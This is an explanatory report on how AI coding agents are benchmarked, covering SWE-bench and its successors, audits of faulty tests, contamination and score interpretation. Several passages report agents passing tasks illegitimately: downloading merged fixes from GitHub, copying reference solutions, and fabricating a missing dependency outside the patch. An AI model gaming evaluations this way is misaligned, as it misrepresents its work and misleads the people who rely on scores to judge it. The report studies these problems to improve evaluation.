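# Can Current AI Coding Agents Automate Software Engineering? The Evidence from Real Repository Work

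## What is a coding agent, and how is its work on a repository scored?

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and executing commands, until it submits a change to a software project. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Earlier coding assistants mostly completed a line or answered a question, and a programmer added the result to the project by hand. An agent takes the whole request, finds the relevant code among what may be thousands of files, and returns an edit. Researchers measure how well agents do this mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The most influential one, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from the history of real projects.

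### What engineers do with a repository

A repository holds the files of one software project and the record of every change to them. Much of the daily work on it begins with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. An engineer reads the issue, tries to reproduce the problem, finds the code responsible, and writes a patch, a set of line-by-line edits. Usually the engineer also adds a test, a short piece of code that runs the program on a known input and checks the result. The engineer then submits the work for review as a pull request. Automated systems build the project with the proposed changes and run its tests, a step called continuous integration (CI). A maintainer, who has authority over the project, reads the change, may ask for revisions, and either merges it into the main code or rejects it.

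Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. A maintainer also considers whether the change fits the design, whether the next engineer will understand it, and whether it belongs in the project at all. Most benchmarks score changes by tests alone because a computer can run tests thousands of times at little cost, and there is no equally cheap substitute for a maintainer's review.

### Inside the loop

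OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how a coding agent works in a loop. Software around the model puts the user's request into a block of instructions for the model. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software runs it and adds the output to that text, and the model replies again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another action.

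Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built an early system of this kind at Princeton and recorded what it did at each turn. Its steps are still a fair guide to what an agent does:

1. Search. The model issues a command that looks for a file name or a string of text. SWE-agent's search tool returned at most 50 matches, and beyond that only a message suggesting a narrower query.
2. Read. The model opens a file, in SWE-agent's case through a window of 100 lines that it can scroll.
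3. Edit. The model replaces a range of lines. A syntax checker threw out edits that broke the code and showed the model the error.
4. Run. The model executes something, often a small script that reproduces the bug, or the project's own tests.
5. Revise. The output goes back into the text, and the model edits again if the problem persists.
6. Submit. The accumulated edits become the patch.

In practice the steps overlap. SWE-agent usually began by reproducing the bug or locating it, and from about the fifth turn it mostly alternated between editing and running code. More than half of its runs included at least one failed edit. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

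The harness is everything around the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, define it as the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools, and the management of context (the text the model can see). Context needs managing because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run can exceed that limit.

The harness can change how many tasks the same model solves. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of a 300-task sample with Yang and colleagues' purpose-built tools, and 11% with only an ordinary command line. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a large effect when the context was limited to 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A harness that shortened old tool output and intervened when work stalled raised the same model's complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

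Under more ordinary conditions the advantage looks much smaller. Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses and found no consistent winner. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result between pass and fail on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness unchanged. Some pairings of model and harness did show large gaps. The harness OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one rival by 14 points with another model. It therefore seems safest to attribute a score to the model and harness together, and to distrust small differences between harnesses unless someone has repeated the runs.

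### The SWE-bench recipe

To score an agent automatically, a benchmark must tell a correct patch from a wrong one without an engineer reading it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this using merged pull requests from projects' histories that fixed an issue and added tests. The issue is the task, the merged fix is a reference solution, and the tests check other patches.

SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. Each project was then installed as it stood before the fix, and the new tests were run with and without the human fix. A candidate was kept only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with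 it. SWE-bench also dropped cases whose tests called functions that the fix itself had introduced, since an agent could not be expected to guess their names. That left 2,294 tasks.

Each task has four parts. The agent gets the issue text and the code before the fix. It does not get the reference solution (the human patch, often called the gold patch) or the hidden tests, which fall into two groups:

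- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Its issue is about 140 words long, and its repository has nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The reference solution changes about 15 of those lines, usually inside a single function. So the edit is generally small, but the model must find where to make it in a very large codebase.

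A script scores each attempt. It restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and there is no partial credit. A test missing from the output counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

The patch need not resemble the human one, which is a strength because most bugs have several good fixes. But Jimenez and colleagues found that model-written code could pass the tests and still be less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than a person's, and they wrote that tests alone could not guarantee reliable work.

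Another difficulty is that the tasks come from public project history, so the answers are on the internet. When Liu and Han left web access on in early trials, 71% of the runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub, the site that hosts these projects. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also blocks the network and deletes any project history later than the issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It instructs the model not to change the tests, because an agent that renames a function and updates the visible tests to match would still fail the hidden ones.

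### One task, from issue to verdict

Pylint is a program that reads Python code and prints warnings about it. One warning flags comments that start with a tag such as TODO, and users can supply their own tags through the "notes" setting. In the issue behind task pylint-5859, a user had set the tags to `YES` and `???` and run pylint on a file with one comment for each tag. Pylint flagged the `YES` comment but not the `???` comment.

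Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent's full run on this task. The agent created a file with the two comments from the issue and ran pylint on it. Pylint gave one warning, which confirmed the bug. The agent then searched the repository for `--notes`, the setting as a user types it, but got an error because the search program treated the two dashes as one of its own options. A second try failed the same way. A search for `notes` found 24 matches in eleven files. Nine of the matches were in `misc.py`, which the agent opened.

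The fault was in the pattern that recognises tags. It required a "word boundary" right after the tag, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other kind of character. In the user's file a colon followed `???`, and neither a question mark nor a colon is a letter, digit or underscore, so pylint found no match. The agent rewrote the condition to accept either the end of the text or any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. It ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its scratch file and submitted. It never ran pylint's own tests.

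The hidden tests passed, which is all the score records, so the task counts as solved. But the agent's patch is not equivalent to the human-written reference patch, which accepts only a colon, a space or the end of the text after a tag. Given a comment like `# TODO(anna)`, the agent's version prints a warning and the reference version does not. Both patches pass every hidden test, so none of the tests covers that case. Yang and colleagues suspected that the agent's looser pattern might have side effects. On this input, though, only the agent's patch preserves pylint's old behaviour, so a maintainer could reasonably prefer either.

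### How SWE-bench Verified came about, and what is in it

Many of the original tasks turned out to be unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to release a cleaned subset. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of an unfair task from scikit-learn. A user reports that the program ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test passes only if the program prints a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see, so an agent could fix the problem sensibly and still fail. In a fair task from the algebra library SymPy, the issue shows a formula that crashes a function, and the hidden test checks that the same formula now works.

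OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, chosen at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. The highest of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or 3 on either question removed the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Including those with other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, it selected as many as it could with an estimated fixing time above one hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

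OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably overzealous. The filter also changed what the benchmark measures. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the original contained many tasks that no agent could fairly pass.

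Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reviewed the 500 tasks for Epoch AI. Most of them are small:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

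The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers attempt four tasks from the shortest band, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks is a tiny sample, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. Even if the true times were two or three times the estimates, most of the benchmark's tasks would take a few hours or less.

About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and more than 80% come from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The projects are famous and public, so a model's training data very likely includes their code and perhaps the fixes.

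Brand and Denain also note a drawback of the careful filtering, which is that it keeps requests that are clear and have a definite solution, whereas engineers often get unclear requests with no definite solution. They estimated that 5 to 10% of the remaining tasks were faulty, but considered the benchmark, within its limits, much more realistic than earlier self-contained programming puzzles.

### Rising scores and three different claims

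Scores rose quickly. In October 2023 the best result on the full benchmark was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2, which worked without a loop. It received the issue and some retrieved files and had to write the patch in one go. SWE-agent reached 12.47% in 2024. On the Verified set, GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024, and Claude 3.7 had reached 70.2% by June 2025, according to Brand and Denain. In October 2026 Liu and Han reported that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95% of 391 mostly short tasks, depending on the harness, and 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest. These scores are not directly comparable because the task sets and harnesses changed. Later audits also discredited a good part of what the high scores seemed to show, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

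Even a score that was entirely sound would leave room for three claims that people often run together:

- An agent can do a task. At least one attempt produces a patch that does what the issue asked. A benchmark like SWE-bench speaks to this most directly, as far as its tests are good.
- An agent does the task dependably. It succeeds again when someone runs it again, so that a person could hand the work over without checking every result. A steady average can hide a lot of variation here, as Liu and Han's 13% of flipped tasks suggests, and only repeated runs can measure it.
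- An agent can do an engineer's job. That includes working out what a vague request means, choosing between designs, getting a change past a reviewer and looking after the code for years. Brand and Denain judged that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own, and that this would leave engineers with system design, new features and the more creative problems.

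## Do the best-known benchmark scores measure what they claim to?

The best-known benchmark scores measure only roughly what they claim to. AI companies have mostly quoted two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In both, a substantial minority of tasks had faulty tests or misleading instructions, and models had already seen some of the answers or could look them up. As a result, some correct patches fail, which lowers scores, while some incomplete or copied ones pass, which raises them. Both benchmarks still separate strong models from weak ones, but they are a poor guide to how much software engineering work an agent can do, or to which of two models with similar scores is better.

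### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or a person.

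The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it required details of the developers' solution. In task pylint-4551, for example, a user asked for Pylint's class diagrams to show Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so an agent can get the diagrams right and still fail because the test file crashes when it loads. SWE-bench's filter for such cases missed this one.

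Another 18.8% had tests that are too wide, meaning they check for behavior the issue doesn't describe. In sympy-18199, a user reports that a function for solving xⁿ = a (mod p) leaves out the answer zero when p divides a. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues and extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, so OpenAI's models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed tests for the other issues.

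The 59.4% of 138 tasks comes to 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 and passed everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. So the slowdown may have come largely from the tasks. But a model could score higher than 83.6%, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It could do this only by guessing the unstated details or by already knowing them.

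The audit would also have missed most tasks whose tests are too weak. Weak tests let incorrect solutions pass, so these tasks would mostly be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, and OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared the issue with the pull request behind it for all 500 tasks and judged 68 (13.6%) to be mismatched. In 30 of the 68, the merged fix was defective or incomplete and needed follow-up work, a problem OpenAI did not list. They counted only one task whose tests demand exact wording missing from the issue, while OpenAI found narrow tests in about 49. The two lists probably overlap only in part, in which case the true number of faulty tasks is higher than either count.

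### Answers the models had already seen

The second problem was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model graded the replies, and for the strongest cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

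All three models could reproduce the reference solution, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Given a fragment of one Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from a change to the astronomy library Astropy. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern for valid usernames.

Memory of this kind can also let a model pass an unfair test. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

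OpenAI wrote that models that had seen the tasks were more likely to succeed, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Models recited some fixes, which doesn't show that they could recite most of them, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that scores are inflated by an unknown amount. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had seen fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had produced a complete reference solution word for word.

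### How SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be better

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, split into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects and is kept private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups.

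The design tries to fix three weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified:

- Contamination. The open-source projects all use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to keep the code out of commercial training data. It is a legal deterrent only, since anyone can still download the code.
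- Small tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro excludes trivial edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. No project contributes more than 100 tasks.
- Unclear requests. People rewrote each issue as a problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests expect particular function or class names, the task states them, which should prevent failures like the pylint one.

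The drawback of the last change is that agents working on SWE-Bench Pro get a much more detailed brief than engineers usually do. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing whether models can carry out a specified change, not whether they can resolve ambiguity.

At launch, GPT-5 had the top score on the public set, 23.3%, and scored 14.9% on the commercial set. Eight months later, the best public-set score was 80.3%. Some of that rise came from the test conditions. Scale Labs ran some models with a limit of 50 turns and a capped budget, and others with 250 turns and no cap on cost. On its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort now scores 41.8%, and the highest score is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

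### Two audits of the replacement

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent auditor who had used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks urged people not to adopt it. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task is to let users of the forum software NodeBB register without an email address, yet the tests always supply one. In another task, the tests reject correct solutions. The developers of Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the hidden tests check for that mistaken behavior.

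OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks itself in July 2026, and published the results in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

1. AI agents based on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them tell a detail that an engineer could infer from one that nobody could. A researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
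2. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the task and its reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They labelled 249 as broken (34.1%).

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: tests that were too strict about implementation details, prompts that left out requirements the tests enforced, tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass, and prompts that pointed the agent in the wrong direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. The two reviews disagreed most about the weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

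OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It named no replacement but called for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers.

OpenAI had a stake in this judgment. In an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro in June, Codex overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. But Scale's own later review found similarly extensive faults.

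### What can a score of 80.3% mean?

A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, and the other 482 are sound, at least 105 of those passes must be on broken tasks.

Let b be the share of broken tasks, p the pass rate on sound tasks and q the pass rate on broken ones. The score is

(1 − b)p + bq

If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% could come from a model that passed every broken task and 70% of the sound ones, or from a model that passed every sound task and 42% of the broken ones. The score alone doesn't distinguish these two models, although most people would describe them very differently.

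Weak tests can account for some of the 105 passes, because they let incomplete fixes through. But the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes need another explanation. In those cases the model may have guessed an unstated detail from the project's conventions, remembered it from training, or found the answer somewhere. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. An agent can therefore score above the share of sound tasks without cheating. But such a score doesn't show that the agent completed 80% of the requested work, and even a deserved pass doesn't show that a maintainer would merge the patch.

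On SWE-Bench Pro, too, some agents could retrieve the merged fix from the project's history or from the internet. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports that agents did this, and CAIS blocked both routes in its own runs. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark for the same reason. Scale later gave the clearest measure of the effect. A frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when GitHub was blocked.

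### Scale's reply

Scale published a revised benchmark in autumn 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale and the AI company Reflection AI, describes a review of all 731 public tasks, in which AI agents flagged problems and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours ruling on them. The researchers rewrote instructions that left out something the tests required, but never changed a test to suit an instruction. If the tests were at fault, the researchers usually dropped the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve each rewritten task from the text alone.

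| Fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In total they repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, or 66% of the benchmark in all. About half of that total is work on the grading setup, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. The first four rows cover faults in the tasks themselves and add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, close to OpenAI's 30%. Most of those faults cause correct work to fail.

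Dan and colleagues also closed the leaks by letting the agent connect only to the model during a run and by grading its patch on a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy caught agents that would otherwise have passed by fabricating a missing software dependency outside their patch.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4%, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solved 87.2%. Some of the repairs to the tasks were small. One task from Vuls, a security scanner, required the program to report an app as "Sample", but the instruction led agents to report "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before, but all five that Dan and colleagues compared solved it once the instruction mentioned removing the ending.

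These results are good evidence that faulty tasks, more than any lack of ability, held down scores on the original version. They are weaker evidence of how agents would do on unfamiliar work, because the repairs made the instructions more explicit and the projects and their fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues note that their protocol stops an agent from looking up an answer during a run, but the model may still have memorised it in training.

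### Tools for building better tasks

Repairing one benchmark by hand took hundreds of hours, so other researchers want to automate the checking. Wang and colleagues built PAIChecker, in which three AI agents look for different kinds of mismatch between an issue and its pull request, a fourth combines their findings, and a final step checks the result against the code. With the best underlying model, it agreed with human labels on about 92% of tasks in two other datasets, which is accurate enough to direct reviewers to suspicious tasks, though it still makes mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) similarly uses an agent to judge whether a task's description is clear enough and whether its tests are adequate.

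Rebuilding years-old versions of a project is slow and often fails. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool that takes a merged pull request and undoes its effect in the project's current code, so that the bug it fixed returns or the feature it added disappears. The tool keeps the task only if the relevant tests pass before the change is undone, fail afterwards, and pass again after a repair. It produced 900 usable tasks from 1,130 pull requests.

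Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the original tasks and the same share of the rebuilt ones, with the same outcome on both versions in 89.7% of cases. This makes the rebuilt tasks a fair substitute, but it also means they share many of the originals' weaknesses. The three-stage check shows that the tests detect the missing change, but not that they would accept a different correct solution.

Qi and colleagues also made 1,000 tasks from 11 private codebases, where a model is much less likely to have seen the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11% of them in an average attempt and 14.6% at least once in three attempts. It solved 95.5% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Memorised answers may explain part of this gap, but the instructions also differ. For 727 of the private tasks, the agent received little more than the title of a pull request, whereas SWE-Bench Pro lists the requirements.

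### Do flawed benchmarks still rank models correctly?

A benchmark can give every model the wrong absolute score and still rank the models correctly if its faults affect them all about equally. Some evidence suggests that rankings do hold up. When Wang and colleagues removed their 68 mismatched tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ranked the 131 agents on its leaderboard again, most of the agents that changed rank moved only one or two places, and pass rates rose by 2.8 points on average. Qi and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on original and rebuilt tasks and got the same order on both for every type of work.

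But 84 of the 131 agents changed rank, including those in nine of the top ten positions, and buyers mostly care about the top. Leaked answers also affect models unevenly, since some agents look for them and others do not. Changing only the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 mini narrowly beat the smaller GPT-5.4 nano in a plain command-line harness, 38.3% to 37.4%, but lost to it in Codex, 50.7% to 52.1%.

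The repaired SWE-Bench Pro offers another check. Morph, a company that sells services for coding agents, has collected the scores that developers reported on the original version. Four of those models also appear in Dan and colleagues' results:

| Model | Original SWE-Bench Pro (developer-reported) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% |
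| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% |

The four models score about the same on the original tasks. On the repaired tasks, Haiku falls from first to last, five points behind the next model. Haiku ran in a simpler harness on V2, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, a benchmark on which a third of the tasks pass or fail for the wrong reasons will tend to hide real differences of this size. The original scores could distinguish a model scoring 20% from one scoring 60%, but they were almost no help in choosing among these four.

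V2 has the opposite problem, because the strongest systems pass nearly every task. Dan and colleagues themselves say that small gaps between these systems are not differences in capability. They also released a harder set of 51 tasks, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it does not separate the top four systems either.

### A proposal to publish the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, that every leaderboard should include an audit trail. This would show, for each score, how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would give both scores.

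OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore cannot check those verdicts or recompute a model's score with the broken tasks excluded. Scale came closer with V2 by releasing the repaired tasks and a count of each type of fault.

An audit trail would not remove contamination, and it would help only if people read it. AI companies already attach warnings to their results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement noted evidence of memorisation next to its SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic gave a similar warning for Claude Opus 4.7, but both companies kept quoting the scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to private benchmarks, which fall further short of it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the tasks were or how they were checked.

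## How many requested changes do the newest agents complete in unfamiliar code?

The newest agents complete about three quarters of the changes in DeepSWE, a benchmark of unpublished changes to public projects. The best results are a little over a third on Real-SWE, which uses private company code, and about a third on Senior SWE-Bench, which grades the quality of the code as well as its behaviour. Much of this range comes from how the tests work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has scored from 11% to 95.5%, depending on the test.

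### DeepSWE: unpublished changes to public projects

DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers. Its 113 tasks cover 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote every task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged fix for a model to memorise or download. According to Epoch AI, the agent works in a sealed container without internet access, and a hand-written program then checks how the changed software behaves. The checks don't depend on a particular implementation, which should avoid the overly narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

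The changes are large. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent analysis of the tasks, reports a median request of 273 words and a median reference solution of 612 added lines, with 38 hidden tests per task. A typical reference solution in the original SWE-bench changed about 15 lines.

Each model attempts the full set four times, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. An attempt fails if it runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. Every model runs in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. Using one harness makes the comparison fairer, but the models might do better or worse inside products such as Claude Code or Codex.

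In November the developer of the Sage models published a set of DeepSWE scores in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026):

| Model | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6% |
| Sage S2.1 Flash | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.7% |

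The top of the list is effectively a tie, because GPT-6.1 Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by about one task, which is worth 0.9 points. Scores were even closer on the *DeepSWE* leaderboard run by Mercor, another company that sells data and expert labour to AI developers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% there on 4 October. Gemini had the lowest of the four scores, but it had 73.8% on Datacurve's own leaderboard in September, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects scores. That 2.4-point difference between the two leaderboards is larger than the 0.9-point spread among the four models on Mercor's.

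The four models that tied on DeepSWE were 34.8 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a benchmark from the talent company Toptal, so the tie doesn't mean they are equally good.

These scores are good evidence that agents can usually build a substantial change from a clear description. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar code, because the 91 projects are public and the models have probably trained on much of their code, even though they have never seen the requested changes. Tests on private companies' repositories are better for measuring how agents handle code they are unlikely to have seen.

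### Real-SWE: ten tasks from private companies

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from production code that the company licensed from other businesses, including the makers of an event-invitation app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance platform that has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

In one task, a billing service is about to reopen, but all its invoices omit tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some rely on an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. The agent has to handle all three cases and leave exempt customers untaxed. It must send the tax service the right addresses and product category, and still issue the invoice if the service rejects an address. It must also report each sale once the invoice is settled. The request is about 170 words long and doesn't say where in the code any of this happens.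 The agent can test its work against running copies of the tax service and the ledger.

Eight pairs of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in total, or 80 per pair:

| Model | Harness | Successful runs out of 80 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
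| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 13 | 16.2% |

Ten tasks provide only limited evidence. Repeating each task eight times reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky run, but not the effect of which ten tasks Specific Labs happened to choose. If all tasks were equally hard, so that the 80 runs were independent samples, the margin of error on the top score would be about 11 points either way. If a model either always solved a task or never did, there would effectively be only ten observations, and the margin would be about 30 points. The true margin is between these two. Replacing one task that Fable 5.1 always fails with one that it always solves would add ten points to its score, twice its lead over GPT-6 Astra.

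The ranking is therefore nearly useless, at least for comparing agents that rank next to each other. The low scores overall are harder to dismiss. Even with the widest margin of error, GPT-6 Astra's result on Real-SWE would be below its 74.1% on DeepSWE. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored low, at 11%, on the private tasks made with Change2Task. But outsiders can't easily check Real-SWE's private tasks for faulty graders, the way auditors checked SWE-Bench Pro's, so grading errors may account for some of the failures.

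### Senior SWE-Bench: short requests and stricter grading

Snorkel AI, which also sells training data, designed its benchmark, *Senior SWE-Bench*, around the way people talk to coding agents. It compares its own request to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, which is 639 characters long and mentions no names from the code, with the SWE-Bench Pro version, which is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39.

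With a request this short, fixed tests would again call functions by names the agent can't know. Snorkel instead uses a validation agent, a second AI agent that reads the submitted code and writes tests to fit it. Human experts supply the recipes that specify which behaviour to test. Very different solutions can therefore pass, but an AI-written test can be wrong, and two patches for the same task may not face exactly the same tests.

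Snorkel counts a patch as a basic solve if it behaves correctly. To count as a "tasteful" solve, the patch must also earn more than half the marks on a rubric (a list of grading criteria), avoid excess code, and follow the existing project's practices. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, act as judges, and Snorkel averages their scores.

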